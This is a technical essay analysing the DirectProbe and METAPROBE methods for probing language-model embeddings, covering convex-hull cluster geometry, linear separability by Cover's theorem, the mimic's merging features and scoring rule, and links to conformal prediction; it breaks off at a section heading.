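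Let $p$ and $q$ be the closest points of the two hulls. They are usually weighted averages of training examples rather than examples themselves. If $w$ and $b$ satisfy the inequalities above at every example, they also satisfy them at every weighted average, including $p$ and $q$. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

$$2\le w^\top(p-q)\le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert p-q\rVert, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{2}{\lVert w\rVert}\le\lVert p-q\rVert$$

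The band between the surfaces where the score is 1 and −1 has width $2/\lVert w\rVert$. An empty band between the two classes can be no wider than the distance between their convex hulls.

A band of exactly that width exists. Its edges are two flat surfaces, one through $p$ and one through $q$, both at right angles to the line joining them. If an example $x$ from $p$'s cluster lay on $q$'s side of the surface through $p$, a small step from $p$ towards $x$ would stay inside the hull and come closer to $q$. No such example exists, because $p$ is already as close to $q$ as possible. The same argument applies at $q$. The max-margin hyperplane runs midway through the band. *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, by Crisp and Burges, describes it as bisecting the shortest vector joining the hulls. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) gives a full proof and uses "margin" for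 half the width. DirectProbe follows the same convention, so it fits an SVM and doubles the margin to get the full width.

### Findings from 2021

Zhou and Srikumar applied DirectProbe to five tasks and five representations. On part-of-speech tagging, which has 17 labels, it returned 17 clusters for BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and the older model ELMo. It returned 1,487 for RoBERTa-large, even though a linear SVM correctly classified 99.97% of the training examples in that representation, all but about five of 16,860.

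A few badly placed tokens can apparently fragment clusters throughout the space. If one verb lies deep among the nouns, noun clusters can't merge when their combined hull would contain that verb. The nouns then stay split into several clusters, which can block merges of other labels. Zhou and Srikumar suggest treating very small clusters as noise, though they kept them all in 2021. Deleting small clusters after merging doesn't rejoin the larger ones, but removing the five tokens beforehand would probably have brought the number of clusters close to 17.

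Another remedy is to make the hulls less sensitive to single points. Every point of a hull is a weighted average of examples, and Crisp and Burges limit the weight that any one example can have. A limit of 1 gives the ordinary hull, and a limit of $1/n$ for $n$ examples leaves only the centroid. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000) prove in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* that finding the closest points of these reduced hulls is equivalent to fitting a standard SVM to overlapping data. DirectProbe uses ordinary hulls, so an outlier can have a weight of up to 1.

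The number of clusters also poorly predicted which classifier would be most accurate on test data. In the other 24 combinations of task and representation, each label formed one cluster, so a linear classifier could separate any two labels. A neural network was still the most accurate classifier in 17 of those 24.

The distances were more informative. For BERT-base, Zhou and Srikumar computed the smallest distance between differently labelled clusters at each of the 12 layers. On all five tasks it rose and then fell with depth, much as the best classifier's accuracy did. They also compared the last layer before and after fine-tuning, which means training BERT itself further on the task:

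| Task | Smallest distance before | Smallest distance after | Best accuracy before | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition roles | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51% | 81.62% |
| Preposition functions | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13% | 88.40% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59% | 95.95% |
| Semantic relations | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85% | 90.03% |
| Dependency relations | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52% | 94.82% |

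After fine-tuning, the minimum distance between clusters and the classifier's accuracy both rose on every task, but not in proportion. The minimum distance grew eightfold for preposition functions and two and a half times for part-of-speech tags, while accuracy rose by about 2.3 points on both. Distance is an even poorer guide to accuracy when comparing different tasks. Before fine-tuning, preposition roles had the largest minimum distance of any task but the lowest accuracy.

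These distances also depend on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every coordinate of every embedding doubles all the distances but doesn't change the possible ways of dividing the examples. Fine-tuning may have stretched the embeddings as well as moved the labels apart, and the raw distances don't separate the two effects. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two embeddings would remove the effect of uniform stretching.

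Zhou and Srikumar then checked whether classifiers confuse labels whose clusters are close. They divided the range of distances between labels into three equal parts and counted the best classifier's errors in each. Most label pairs can fall in the lowest part, so the share of errors there means little without the share of pairs:

| Task | Label pairs | Share of pairs in the lowest third of the distance range | Share of errors on those pairs |
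|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition roles | 1,035 | 54% | 97.17% |
| Preposition functions | 780 | 42% | 96.88% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 136 | 75% | 99.19% |
| Semantic relations | 45 | 44% | 93.20% |
| Dependency relations | 1,081 | 86% | 99.97% |

No errors fell in the top third of the range on any task. For preposition functions, the errors were strikingly concentrated in the lowest third. Concentration there is less informative for dependency relations, because the lowest third contained 86% of the pairs.

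Label frequency may account for part of the pattern. Adding an example to a cluster can enlarge its hull but never shrink it, so the distance to other clusters can only fall or stay the same. Frequent labels therefore tend to be closer to other labels, and they also have most of the test examples, which gives the classifier more chances to make errors on them. A fairer comparison would measure distances from an equal number of examples per label and divide the errors by the number of test examples.

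The clusters also provide a simple classifier, which gives a new example the label of the cluster with the nearest hull. With RoBERTa-base, it correctly labelled the roles of 78.56% of the test prepositions, against 79.85% for the best trained classifier. The gap was wider for semantic relations, at 78.58% against 85.55%. Zhou and Srikumar found that this rule always did better than one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the single closest training example. A hull includes the space between its examples. If two TIME examples lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a new point at (0, 1) is 1.41 from each example but only 1 from their hull.

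The nearest-neighbour probe listed as a baseline in *METAPROBE* (2023) is probably the nearest-cluster rule. Its accuracies match the nearest-cluster accuracies in the 2021 paper to within 0.01 points in five of the six settings that the two papers share.

A mismatch between the nearest cluster and the gold label can also reveal a doubtful annotation. In "our new mobile number is", the annotators labelled "our" as GESTALT, but the word's BERT embedding lay near POSSESSOR, a narrower category within GESTALT. Zhou and Srikumar note that POSSESSOR is defensible if a phone number counts as a possession with monetary value.

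### When any labels would separate

One cluster per label can be evidence that a model has organised its embeddings by label, depending on the number of examples and dimensions.

There are eight ways to give each of three points one of two labels. If the points lie in a plane but not all on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in all eight cases. With four points, a line can separate the labels in 14 of the 16 cases. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the cases where opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners don't. In $d$ dimensions, a flat surface can separate every labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position, which means roughly that the points have no special alignments, such as three on a line.

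Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for larger sets. Let $S(N,d)$ be the number of labellings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a flat surface can separate. Now add a point. If a separating surface for the old points can pass through the new one, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the surface through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so

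$$S(N+1,d)=S(N,d)+S(N,d-1)$$

For the fourth point in the plane, this gives 8 + 6 = 14. Repeating the step and dividing by all $2^N$ labellings gives the share that is separable:

$$\frac{S(N,d)}{2^N}=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 up to $N=d+1$ and exactly one half at $N=2(d+1)$. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that the probability falls more steeply as $d$ grows. In hundreds of dimensions, almost all labellings are linearly separable below $2(d+1)$ points and almost none are above it.

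In 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate up to 769 points in general position under every two-way labelling, and 1,538 points under half of the labellings. DirectProbe found 46 clusters for the preposition roles, one fewer than the 47 labels counted in *METAPROBE*, probably because one label occurs only in the test set. The 4,282 training examples average 93 per role, or 186 per pair of roles. If the embeddings are in general position, a hyperplane can separate 186 of them however they are divided into two groups.

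Some roles are much more frequent than others, but at most 250 of the 1,035 pairs of roles can contain more than 769 examples. This is because each example belongs to 45 pairs, so the sizes of all the pairs add up to 192,690. In the remaining pairs, at least three quarters of the total, the labels would be separable however the annotators had assigned them.

The same calculation shows that the version space determines little about new prepositions on this task. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one separating surface puts it with the first group and another puts it with the second. Adding a test preposition to an average pair of roles makes 187 points, far below 769, so every new preposition in general position is ambiguous for such a pair. If the 1,010 task-classifiers nevertheless agree on its label, the agreement must come from how training selects among the classifiers that fit. Cover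 left out the bunching of examples by category and training methods that place the boundary midway between the groups, both of which could matter here.

Part-of-speech tagging is a much harder test of separability. It has 16,860 training tokens and 17 labels, so each pair of labels has 1,984 tokens on average. In the 768 dimensions of BERT-base or RoBERTa-base, the chance that a random labelling of that many points is separable is below $10^{-22}$, so finding 17 clusters, one per label, reflects a real relation between embeddings and labels.

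In 1,024 dimensions, the size of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ELMo, the result is less impressive. The approximation for large sets in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives about a 93% chance that an average pair would be linearly separable even if its tokens were labelled at random. Only pairs with well above 1,984 tokens are then a severe test. The 1,487 clusters of RoBERTa-large are also more puzzling, because it has more dimensions than RoBERTa-base and should separate the same tokens more easily.

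### Distances and the shuffled-label control

Zhou and Srikumar can reply that their case rests on distances as well as separability. Cover's count includes separations however narrow the gap, whereas the layer and fine-tuning results concern the gap's width. The nearest-cluster rule is stronger support, because its score of 78.56% comes from test prepositions that weren't used to form the clusters. If the labels were random, the rule could do no better than guessing from label frequencies. A new example's distances to the clusters therefore contain information about its role, even though the separation of the clusters is nearly guaranteed.

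The distances between clusters need a baseline, because random labels can also produce wide gaps. Suppose all the embeddings lie at distance $R$ from their overall mean, in directions at right angles to one another. The convex hulls of two random groups of $n$ examples are then $R\sqrt{2/n}$ apart. For $n=93$ this is about $0.15R$, even though the labels are unrelated to the embeddings. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which should make the random gaps narrower, but the size of this effect has to be measured.

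A shuffled-label control would provide a baseline for the gaps between the roles' hulls. A researcher would keep the 4,282 embeddings and the number of examples per role but assign the labels at random, then record whether the hulls of each pair of roles separate and how far apart they are. The researcher would repeat this with perhaps 20 shuffles. The number of examples per role stays fixed because uneven groups are generally easier to separate than even ones. If the real gaps are no wider than the shuffled ones, their widths reflect group sizes and dimensions. If they are clearly wider, the embeddings place different roles further apart than chance would.

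Neither of Zhou and Srikumar's papers reports a shuffled-label control. Such a control would be better if it counted separable pairs rather than clusters, since a few overlapping pairs could break up the layout, as in RoBERTa-large. For part-of-speech tags, a second version should give all occurrences of a word the same random label. Embeddings of the same word tend to lie together, so ordinary shuffling would destroy the grouping by word as well as by part of speech.

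The shuffled-label control could also test the mimic. Task-classifiers trained on shuffled labels still make predictions, and a new mimic built from clusters of the shuffled labels might reproduce them. If it did, that would mean that classifiers follow the geometry of their training data even when the labels are meaningless. This would strengthen the claim that geometry predicts classifiers' outputs, but it would make a mimic's success weaker evidence about the linguistic organisation of the embeddings.

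*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) comes close to such a control. It uses "manifold capacity", the number of classes per dimension at which a flat surface can separate about half of all random divisions of the classes into two sides. One can measure it by reducing the number of dimensions until separation fails half the time. For classes with no structure, Cover's count gives a lower bound of two points per dimension, or 0.04 classes per dimension with the study's 50 examples per class. Language models with random weights stayed close to this bound. In trained BERT, capacity for parts of speech rose through the layers when the model had to predict a hidden word, but fell when the word was visible.

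Separating the preposition roles would also be a more demanding test in fewer dimensions. A researcher could project the embeddings onto fewer and fewer random directions and record when pairs of roles begin to overlap. If the real labels remain separable in far fewer dimensions than shuffled labels do, then having 768 dimensions doesn't fully explain their separation.

### The limit on training examples

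Zhou and Srikumar report that DirectProbe becomes extremely slow above about 20,000 training examples, and the largest dataset in *METAPROBE* has 16,860. The limit probably depends on the layout of the embeddings as well as the number of examples. In the 2021 experiments, the dependency task had 42,081 examples, yet clustering took no more than three hours on any task with BERT-base. Each label there formed a single cluster, so the program could merge all the points that share a label and check for overlaps once. When labels overlap, it has to test many individual merges.

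A random sample of a larger dataset would fit within the limit, but removing examples shrinks the hulls and widens the gaps, so distances from a sample of 20,000 are not comparable with those from the full dataset. Distances from two datasets of different sizes are not comparable either, which matters for a mimic that learns from one and makes predictions on the other.

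## Computing the geometric features and fitting the mimic

A new embedding $x$ could join any of DirectProbe's clusters. For each nearby cluster, Zhou and Srikumar compute 60 numbers and combine them in a weighted sum, then convert the sums into a predicted label distribution. Training adjusts only the weights. More than half of the 60 numbers measure how the layout would change if $x$ joined the cluster. These numbers provide more than distance information, because they can be used to determine which label a linear classifier fitted on the gold labels would give $x$.

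### The features of a point and a cluster

To limit computing time, Zhou and Srikumar use only the ten clusters closest to $x$, called $C_1$ to $C_{10}$ in order of distance. They ignore clusters with a single example, which they treat as outliers. Each feature describes the relation between $x$ and one candidate $C_i$. Some features come in ten versions, one for each nearby cluster $C_j$ that might compete with the candidate.

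| Group | Feature | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-only | Share of the training examples in $C_i$ | 1 |
| | Mean distance between examples of $C_i$ | 1 |
| | Standard deviation of those distances | 1 |
| | Distance from $C_i$ to each $C_j$ | 10 |
| Distance | Whether $x$ is inside the hull of $C_i$ | 1 |
| | Closeness of $x$ to the hull of $C_i$ | 1 |
| | Closeness of $x$ to the centroid of $C_i$ | 1 |
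| | Distance from $x$ to the span of $C_i$ and each $C_j$ | 10 |
| Merging | Whether adding $x$ to $C_i$ causes an overlap | 1 |
| | Change in the distance to each $C_j$ | 10 |
| | Change in the direction of the hyperplane facing each $C_j$ | 10 |
| | Change in the weights of that hyperplane | 10 |
| | Largest value of each of these three changes | 3 |

The cluster-only features describe the candidate and do not depend on $x$. One is the candidate's share of the training examples, which gives the mimic label frequencies, so it can learn whether classifiers tend to predict large clusters. Zhou and Srikumar divide each of the others by a maximum distance, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

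Among the distance features, closeness to the hull is a softmax over negative distances. If $d(x,C_i)$ is the distance from $x$ to the hull of $C_i$, the closeness is

$$\frac{e^{-d(x,C_i)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{10} e^{-d(x,C_l)}}$$

Closeness to the centroid has the same form. Both are larger for nearer clusters and add up to 1 across the candidates. The span feature is for points that lie between two clusters. Zhou and Srikumar use "span" for the line segment between two embeddings, so the span of two clusters $C_i$ and $C_j$ is presumably the hull of their combined points. If $x$ lies in or near this hull, $C_j$ may be a strong competitor for $C_i$.

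The merging features compare the layout before and after $x$ joins the candidate. Let $C_i^+$ be the enlarged cluster, $w_{ij}$ the weight vector of the max-margin hyperplane between $C_i$ and $C_j$, and $w_{ij}^+$ its weight vector after the merger. The three changes are

$$r_{ij}=\frac{d(C_i^+,C_j)}{d(C_i,C_j)},\qquad c_{ij}=1-\frac{w_{ij}^{\top}w_{ij}^+}{\lVert w_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert w_{ij}^+\rVert},\qquad h_{ij}=\frac{\lVert w_{ij}-w_{ij}^+\rVert_1}{\lVert w_{ij}\rVert_1+\lVert w_{ij}^+\rVert_1}$$

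where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. All three are 0 by convention when $j=i$, and 1 when the enlarged cluster overlaps $C_j$, since no separating hyperplane then exists. The cosine distance $c_{ij}$ responds only to a turn of the hyperplane, while $h_{ij}$ also responds to a narrower gap. If the gap halves and the hyperplane keeps its direction, the weights double, so $c_{ij}$ is 0 and $h_{ij}$ is 1/3.

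As defined, $r_{ij}$ has the same value for a harmless merger and an impossible one. The ratio is 1 when the merger changes nothing, shrinks towards 0 as the enlarged cluster approaches $C_j$, and jumps back to 1 when the two overlap. Zhou and Srikumar may have meant one minus the ratio, which would rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and fit the stated conventions.

These features take a lot of computation. With ten candidates and nine competitors for each, every point requires up to 90 comparisons between an enlarged cluster and a competitor, or up to 1.8 million for the 20,000 interpolated points. Using all 46 clusters of the preposition roles would require 2,070 comparisons per point.

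### Scores, probabilities and the loss

Let $\psi(x,C_i)$ be the list of 60 features and $W$ the list of 60 weights. The mimic gives each cluster a score $s_i$, adds the scores of clusters that share a label, and applies the softmax function to the totals:

$$s_i=W^{\top}\psi(x,C_i),\qquad u_y=\sum_{i:\,\mathrm{label}(C_i)=y}s_i,\qquad p_y=\frac{e^{u_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{u_{y'}}}$$

The mimic uses the same weights for every cluster, so one fitted on 47 preposition roles can also run on a task with five labels, such as CoNLL04. A linear probe cannot do this because it has a separate row of weights for each label. CoNLL04 may have fewer than ten clusters, in which case the features for the missing competitors need a neutral value, presumably 0.

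Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target distribution $q$, which comes from the 1,010 task-classifiers, and the mimic's distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\sum_y q_y\log\frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal. Suppose 60% of the classifiers predict LOCUS and 40% predict CIRCUMSTANCE. A mimic that predicts 50–50 has a loss of 0.02, one that predicts 90–10 has a loss of 0.31, and one that predicts 99.9–0.1 has a loss of 2.09. The loss is largest when the mimic gives almost no probability to a label that many classifiers choose, so a mimic gets a lower loss by reproducing the classifiers' disagreement as well as their majority label.

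The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\sum_y (p_y-q_y)\,\Psi_y$$

where $\Psi_y$ is the sum of the feature lists of the clusters labelled $y$. If the mimic gives a label too much probability, a training step moves the weights against the features of that label's clusters. The loss is also convex in $W$, so it has no local minima in which training could get stuck. Two mimics fitted on the same points should therefore end up with nearly the same loss if training runs long enough, which is not true of the networks they imitate. Zhou and Srikumar used batches of 128 points, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 400 iterations.

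### A point closer to the wrong cluster

A small example in the plane shows how the merging features can overrule the distances. Cluster A consists of (0, 0) and (6, 0), and cluster B of (3, 1) and (3, 11). Their hulls are a horizontal segment and a vertical segment just above its middle. The new point is (6, 2.5), and every simple measure of distance favours A:

| Distance from (6, 2.5) to | Cluster A | Cluster B |
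|---|---|---|
| The nearest example | 2.50 | 3.35 |
| The hull | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| The centroid | 3.91 | 4.61 |

Adding the point to A turns A's hull into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (6, 2.5). At x = 3, the triangle reaches a height of 1.25, so it contains B's example at (3, 1) and the clusters overlap.

Adding the point to B instead leaves the max-margin line at height 0.5, because the closest points of the two hulls are still (3, 0) and (3, 1). The new point, at height 2.5, is well on B's side of the line.

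Zhou and Srikumar publish the ten largest weights of a mimic that they trained on ten combinations of dataset and representation. Four of the ten apply to competitors further away than the second, which don't exist here. The other six give the following scores:

| Feature | Weight | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane change facing the nearest cluster (A) | −12.19 | 0 | 0 |
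| Hyperplane change facing the second nearest (B) | −8.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest hyperplane change | −8.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Merger causes an overlap | 5.77 | 1 | 0 |
| Closeness to the centroid | 5.72 | 0.669 | 0.331 |
| Closeness to the hull | 3.86 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| **Score** | | **−4.50** | **3.35** |

The softmax of these two scores gives B a probability of more than 99.9%. The calculation is only an illustration, because the other 50 weights are unpublished. None of them can exceed 3.86 in absolute value, and every feature lies between 0 and 1. Each weight could therefore change the 7.85 difference between the scores by at most 3.86, so it would take at least three of them to reverse the result.

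The scale of the embeddings also affects the mimic's predictions. If every coordinate were ten times larger, the hyperplane features would stay the same, but the closeness features would become almost all-or-nothing, because $e^{-25}$ is far larger than $e^{-30}$. A would then score −1.18 and B 0.03, and B's probability would fall to 77%. A linear classifier, by contrast, would make the same predictions as before if its weights were correspondingly smaller. Dividing by a typical distance would help here too.

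### When a merger leaves the hyperplane unchanged

In the example, the hyperplane stayed in place because the new point was already on B's side and outside the margin. Any new point that is on its own cluster's side and outside the margin leaves the hyperplane in place. For clusters $C_i$ and $C_j$, the max-margin hyperplane is defined by the smallest $w$, with its constant $b$, that satisfies the inequalities of DirectProbe's overlap test. These require a score of at least 1 for every point of $C_i$ and at most −1 for every point of $C_j$.

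Suppose the new point $x$ has a score $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$ of at least 1. Adding $x$ to $C_i$ adds one inequality to the list. Any solution of the new list also solves the old one, so its weight vector is at least as long as $w$. The original $w$ and $b$ also satisfy the new inequality, so they are still a smallest solution.

No other solution has the same length. If two different weight vectors were both the shortest, their average would satisfy all the inequalities and be shorter than either, which is a contradiction. The constant $b$ is also unique, because if it could change while $w$ stayed fixed, there would be slack between the clusters, and a shorter $w$ would also separate them. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) use the same averaging argument in *Learning by Transduction* for an SVM that tolerates errors.

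Conversely, if $f(x)$ is below 1, the old hyperplane violates the new inequality, so the solution either changes or no longer exists. The feature $h_{ij}$ is therefore 0 exactly when the SVM fitted on $C_i$ and $C_j$ puts $x$ on the side of $C_i$, outside the margin. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) calls a training example an essential support vector if removing it changes the SVM. So $h_{ij}$ is positive exactly when $x$ would become an essential support vector if added to $C_i$.

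This result can save computing time, because one multiplication by the old weights shows whether the hyperplane needs refitting. For each pair of clusters, at most one of the two possible mergers leaves the hyperplane unchanged, since $f(x)$ cannot be both at least 1 and at most −1. The shortcut can therefore avoid at most 45 of the 90 refits per point.

When $x$ lies inside the margin, merging it into either class moves the hyperplane. Merging it into $C_i$ requires the score at $x$ to rise by at least $1-f(x)$, to 1 or more. Merging it into $C_j$ requires the score to fall by at least $1+f(x)$, to −1 or less. The merger that agrees with the SVM therefore has the smaller minimum correction, though the hyperplane may have to move further than the minimum.

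Moving the new point in the example down to (6, 0.8) puts it inside the margin. With B as the positive side, its score is 0.6, so the SVM still labels it B.

| Merger of (6, 0.8) | Minimum change of score | Distance ratio $r$ | Cosine distance $c$ | Weight change $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into A | 1.6 | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.31 |
| Into B | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 |

All three changes favour B, but the point is now only 0.8 from A's hull and 3.01 from B's. The published weights give A a score of 3.82 and B a score of −1.58, so the mimic predicts A with over 99% probability. The mimic therefore weighs the SVM's answer against distance rather than simply repeating it.

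A merging feature gives the same prediction as a linear SVM fitted on gold labels, exactly for points outside the margin and approximately for points within it. The ten candidates form 45 pairs, so the mimic can use the predictions of up to 45 such SVMs. Zhou and Srikumar can fairly call these features geometric, since the hulls alone determine a max-margin hyperplane. But the task-classifiers were trained on the same examples and gold labels as the SVMs. If a mimic uses the SVMs' predictions to predict the task-classifiers' outputs, part of its success may come from the ordinary agreement between classifiers with the same training data. That would be less surprising than the same success from distances alone.

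Real embeddings probably resemble the second point more than the first. In the idealised case of equally distant embeddings at right angles to one another, with 93 examples in each of two roles, a new embedding at right angles to all of them has a score of 0, halfway between the groups. Adding it to either role turns the hyperplane slightly, by a cosine distance of about 0.003. Hanneke and Kontorovich cite a proof that the number of essential support vectors is at most $r^2/\gamma^2$, where $r$ is the radius of the data and $\gamma$ is half the gap. Here the limit is 186, the total number of examples, and all of them are essential. Real embeddings have more structure, but in 768 dimensions a new example may still rarely leave the hyperplane unchanged.

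Overlaps should be even rarer among test prepositions, because most pairs of roles are small enough to stay separable whichever role the new point joins. Interpolated points create overlaps more often. A point between two TIME prepositions, for example, lies inside the TIME hull, so adding it to any other cluster makes that cluster overlap TIME. The overlap feature therefore has many positive cases during training and few among the real prepositions used to test the mimic.

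### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction also adds a new example to the data under each possible label. It produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s and describes it as a way of building on an existing prediction model. The procedure is:

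1. Pick a trial label for the new example.
2. Train the model on the old examples together with the new one under that label.
3. Compute how badly each example fits the trained model.
4. Keep the label unless the new example fits worse than nearly all the others.
5. Repeat with every other label.

As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the loop eventually tries the correct label. With that label, a new example from the same source as the old ones is unlikely to be among the worst-fitting. The set therefore contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that this probability is an average over training sets and test examples, so it is not guaranteed for each individual input.

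Like conformal prediction, *METAPROBE* assigns trial labels to the new point, but it has no coverage guarantee. Its merging features measure how far a boundary moves, not how well the new point fits compared with the other examples. A mimic is also meant to match the classifiers' outputs, whereas conformal prediction is used to produce a set of labels that contains the correct one.

The most similar method is one that Gammerman and colleagues first presented in 1998. It adds a new point to the training data under each of two labels in turn and fits an SVM each time. They show that the point must be a support vector, an example that meets its inequality exactly, in at least one of the two fits. Their reasoning resembles the argument that at most one merger can leave a hyperplane unchanged. They tested the method on handwritten 2s and 7s, with 800 training and 100 test digits. It made five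 errors and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary SVM made one error.

Their explanation supports the idea behind the merging features. When the point was a support vector in both fits, the method chose the label whose fit had more support vectors, because this maximised its stated confidence. But the wrong label typically produces more support vectors, because it is harder to fit. A rule that chose the fit with fewer support vectors might have done better, though 100 digits are too few to be sure.

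There is also a theoretical link between refitting and disagreement. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, define formability as the rise in a label's predicted probability at a point after the model trains on that point with that label. They study Bayesian learning, in which predictions average over many plausible models. If a plausible model gives the label probability $P$, observing the label multiplies that model's weight in the average by $P/E[P]$. The average probability therefore rises from $E[P]$ to $E[P^2]/E[P]$, and the formability is

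$$\Phi=\frac{E[P^2]}{E[P]}-E[P]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{E[P]}$$

If half the models give TIME a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, formability is 0.48. If all of them give it 0.51, formability is 0. The response to a trial label reflects how much plausible models disagree, so it is reasonable to expect that mergers can help predict the spread of the 1,010 classifiers' answers.

The parallel is inexact. Formability measures how far the prediction at $x$ shifts, while a merging feature measures how far the boundary must move to include $x$. A point that could join several clusters with little movement of the boundary would probably have high formability for several labels. The 1,010 classifiers are also not a Bayesian sample, and their target distribution comes from label counts rather than averaged probabilities.

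Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution in high dimensions. They compared full conformal prediction with split conformal prediction, which sets examples aside for calibration and doesn't refit the model for each trial label. On embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, the full version produced larger prediction sets than the split version when calibration examples were few or the features had many dimensions. In those conditions the model could fit almost any trial label, so wrong labels entered the set. The preposition roles also have few examples for their number of dimensions, so many mergers may likewise worsen the fit only slightly, whether or not the label is plausible.

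### Missing labels and summed scores

Refitting for each label takes as much computation in conformal prediction as in *METAPROBE*. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reduces this computation by using a lightweight conformal predictor to discard unlikely labels before the refits. This step is allowed an error rate of 0.5%, which is subtracted from the total allowed error rate so that the overall guarantee still holds. The method also updates a linear classifier for each trial label instead of refitting it from scratch. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the method adds about 30 milliseconds per image.

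Zhou and Srikumar's limit of ten clusters serves the same purpose, without an error allowance. They say the limit doesn't change the results because an example is unlikely to merge with a distant cluster. As written, however, the scoring rule still gives some probability to a label with no cluster among the ten, because the label's sum is empty and its total of 0 still enters the softmax. In the worked example, A scored −4.50, so such a label would have about 90 times A's probability.

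Many absent labels together can take a large share of the probability. Suppose the ten nearest clusters of a preposition have ten different roles. The other 37 roles each contribute $e^0=1$ to the denominator of the softmax. A nearby role with a score of 3.35 contributes 28.5, so its probability can't exceed 44%, however low the other nine scores are. It would need a score of at least 5.8 to reach 90%. On a task with few labels and no absent ones, only the differences between scores matter. The general level of the scores therefore affects the probabilities on some tasks but not others, which is awkward when the same mimic is used for both.

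Training can partly compensate by raising the scores of nearby labels. But if the classifiers favour an absent label, the mimic can raise that label's probability only by lowering the scores of all the nearby ones, which raises the probability of every other absent label equally. Removing absent labels from the softmax would stop the mimic from predicting one just because the nearby labels score low. It would also show how often the ten clusters omit the classifiers' majority label, since the mimic could not predict that label in those cases.

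The scoring rule has another unexpected effect when one label has several clusters. Suppose label Y has one nearby cluster with a score of 2, and label Z has two with scores of 1.2 each. The rule adds the scores before the softmax, so Z has a total of 2.4 against Y's 2 and gets 60% of the probability. Applying the softmax to the clusters first, then adding the probabilities of those that share a label, would instead give Y 53%, because $e^2=7.39$ exceeds $2e^{1.2}=6.64$.

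Summing the scores also lets a cluster that fits poorly cancel one that fits well. If a label has one cluster that scores 3.35 and another that scores −4.50, its total is −1.15, which is below the 0 of an absent label. But a point needs to fit only one of a label's clusters, so a poor fit to another shouldn't lower the label's score. If the probabilities were pooled instead, each extra cluster could only add to the label's share.

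The two rules agree when each label has a single cluster, as the preposition roles do in the 2021 experiments. The choice matters when labels are split across several clusters. For example, DirectProbe found 1,487 clusters for part-of-speech tags with RoBERTa-large, so the ten nearest clusters could include several with the same label.

### Why the mimic doesn't use coordinates

The 60 features take some effort to compute, and a formula in the embedding's coordinates would be simpler. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) used genetic programming to evolve such formulas, which combine coordinates by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They call the formulas surrogates, but they fitted them to gold labels by cross-entropy rather than to a classifier's outputs, so the formulas are themselves classifiers and not mimics.

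Each formula also works for only one representation. For both film-review sentiment and newsgroup topics, the most important coordinates of the text model ModernBERT were numbers 687 and 112. These coordinates have no counterpart in another model, which may have 1,024 coordinates, or 768 in an unrelated order. Even rotating the space would break the formulas, because each new coordinate would mix the old ones, although distances between embeddings would stay the same.

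One remedy is to describe a direction with examples. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrote the directions of linear probes as weighted sums of as few as ten of the model's own activations, without losing task performance. Affine transformations of the space, such as rotating, shifting or stretching it, do not affect the resulting probes. *METAPROBE* also uses labelled examples instead of axes, but only rotations and shifts preserve its distances, and stretching one direction can change which cluster is nearest.

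The weight change $h_{ij}$, the feature with the largest published weights, can also change when the space is rotated, because it adds up absolute values coordinate by coordinate. If a merger turns the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), $h_{ij}$ is 1. After a rotation of the whole space by 45 degrees, the same turn gives 0.5, though no distance or SVM prediction has changed. In 768 dimensions the effect should be small when a change is spread over many coordinates, and larger when a few coordinates dominate. Using Euclidean lengths in the formula for $h_{ij}$ would remove this dependence on the axes.

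## Measuring agreement with the imitated classifiers

A mimic's fidelity is its agreement with the task-classifiers, which is different from its accuracy against the gold labels. Zhou and Srikumar aim to predict the classifiers' outputs, but the test results they publish are only accuracies. In most settings, their mimic is about as accurate as the classifiers it imitates. For the preposition roles, the reported accuracies are compatible with the mimic and an average classifier agreeing on anywhere from 57% to 99% of the test examples.

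### The published accuracies

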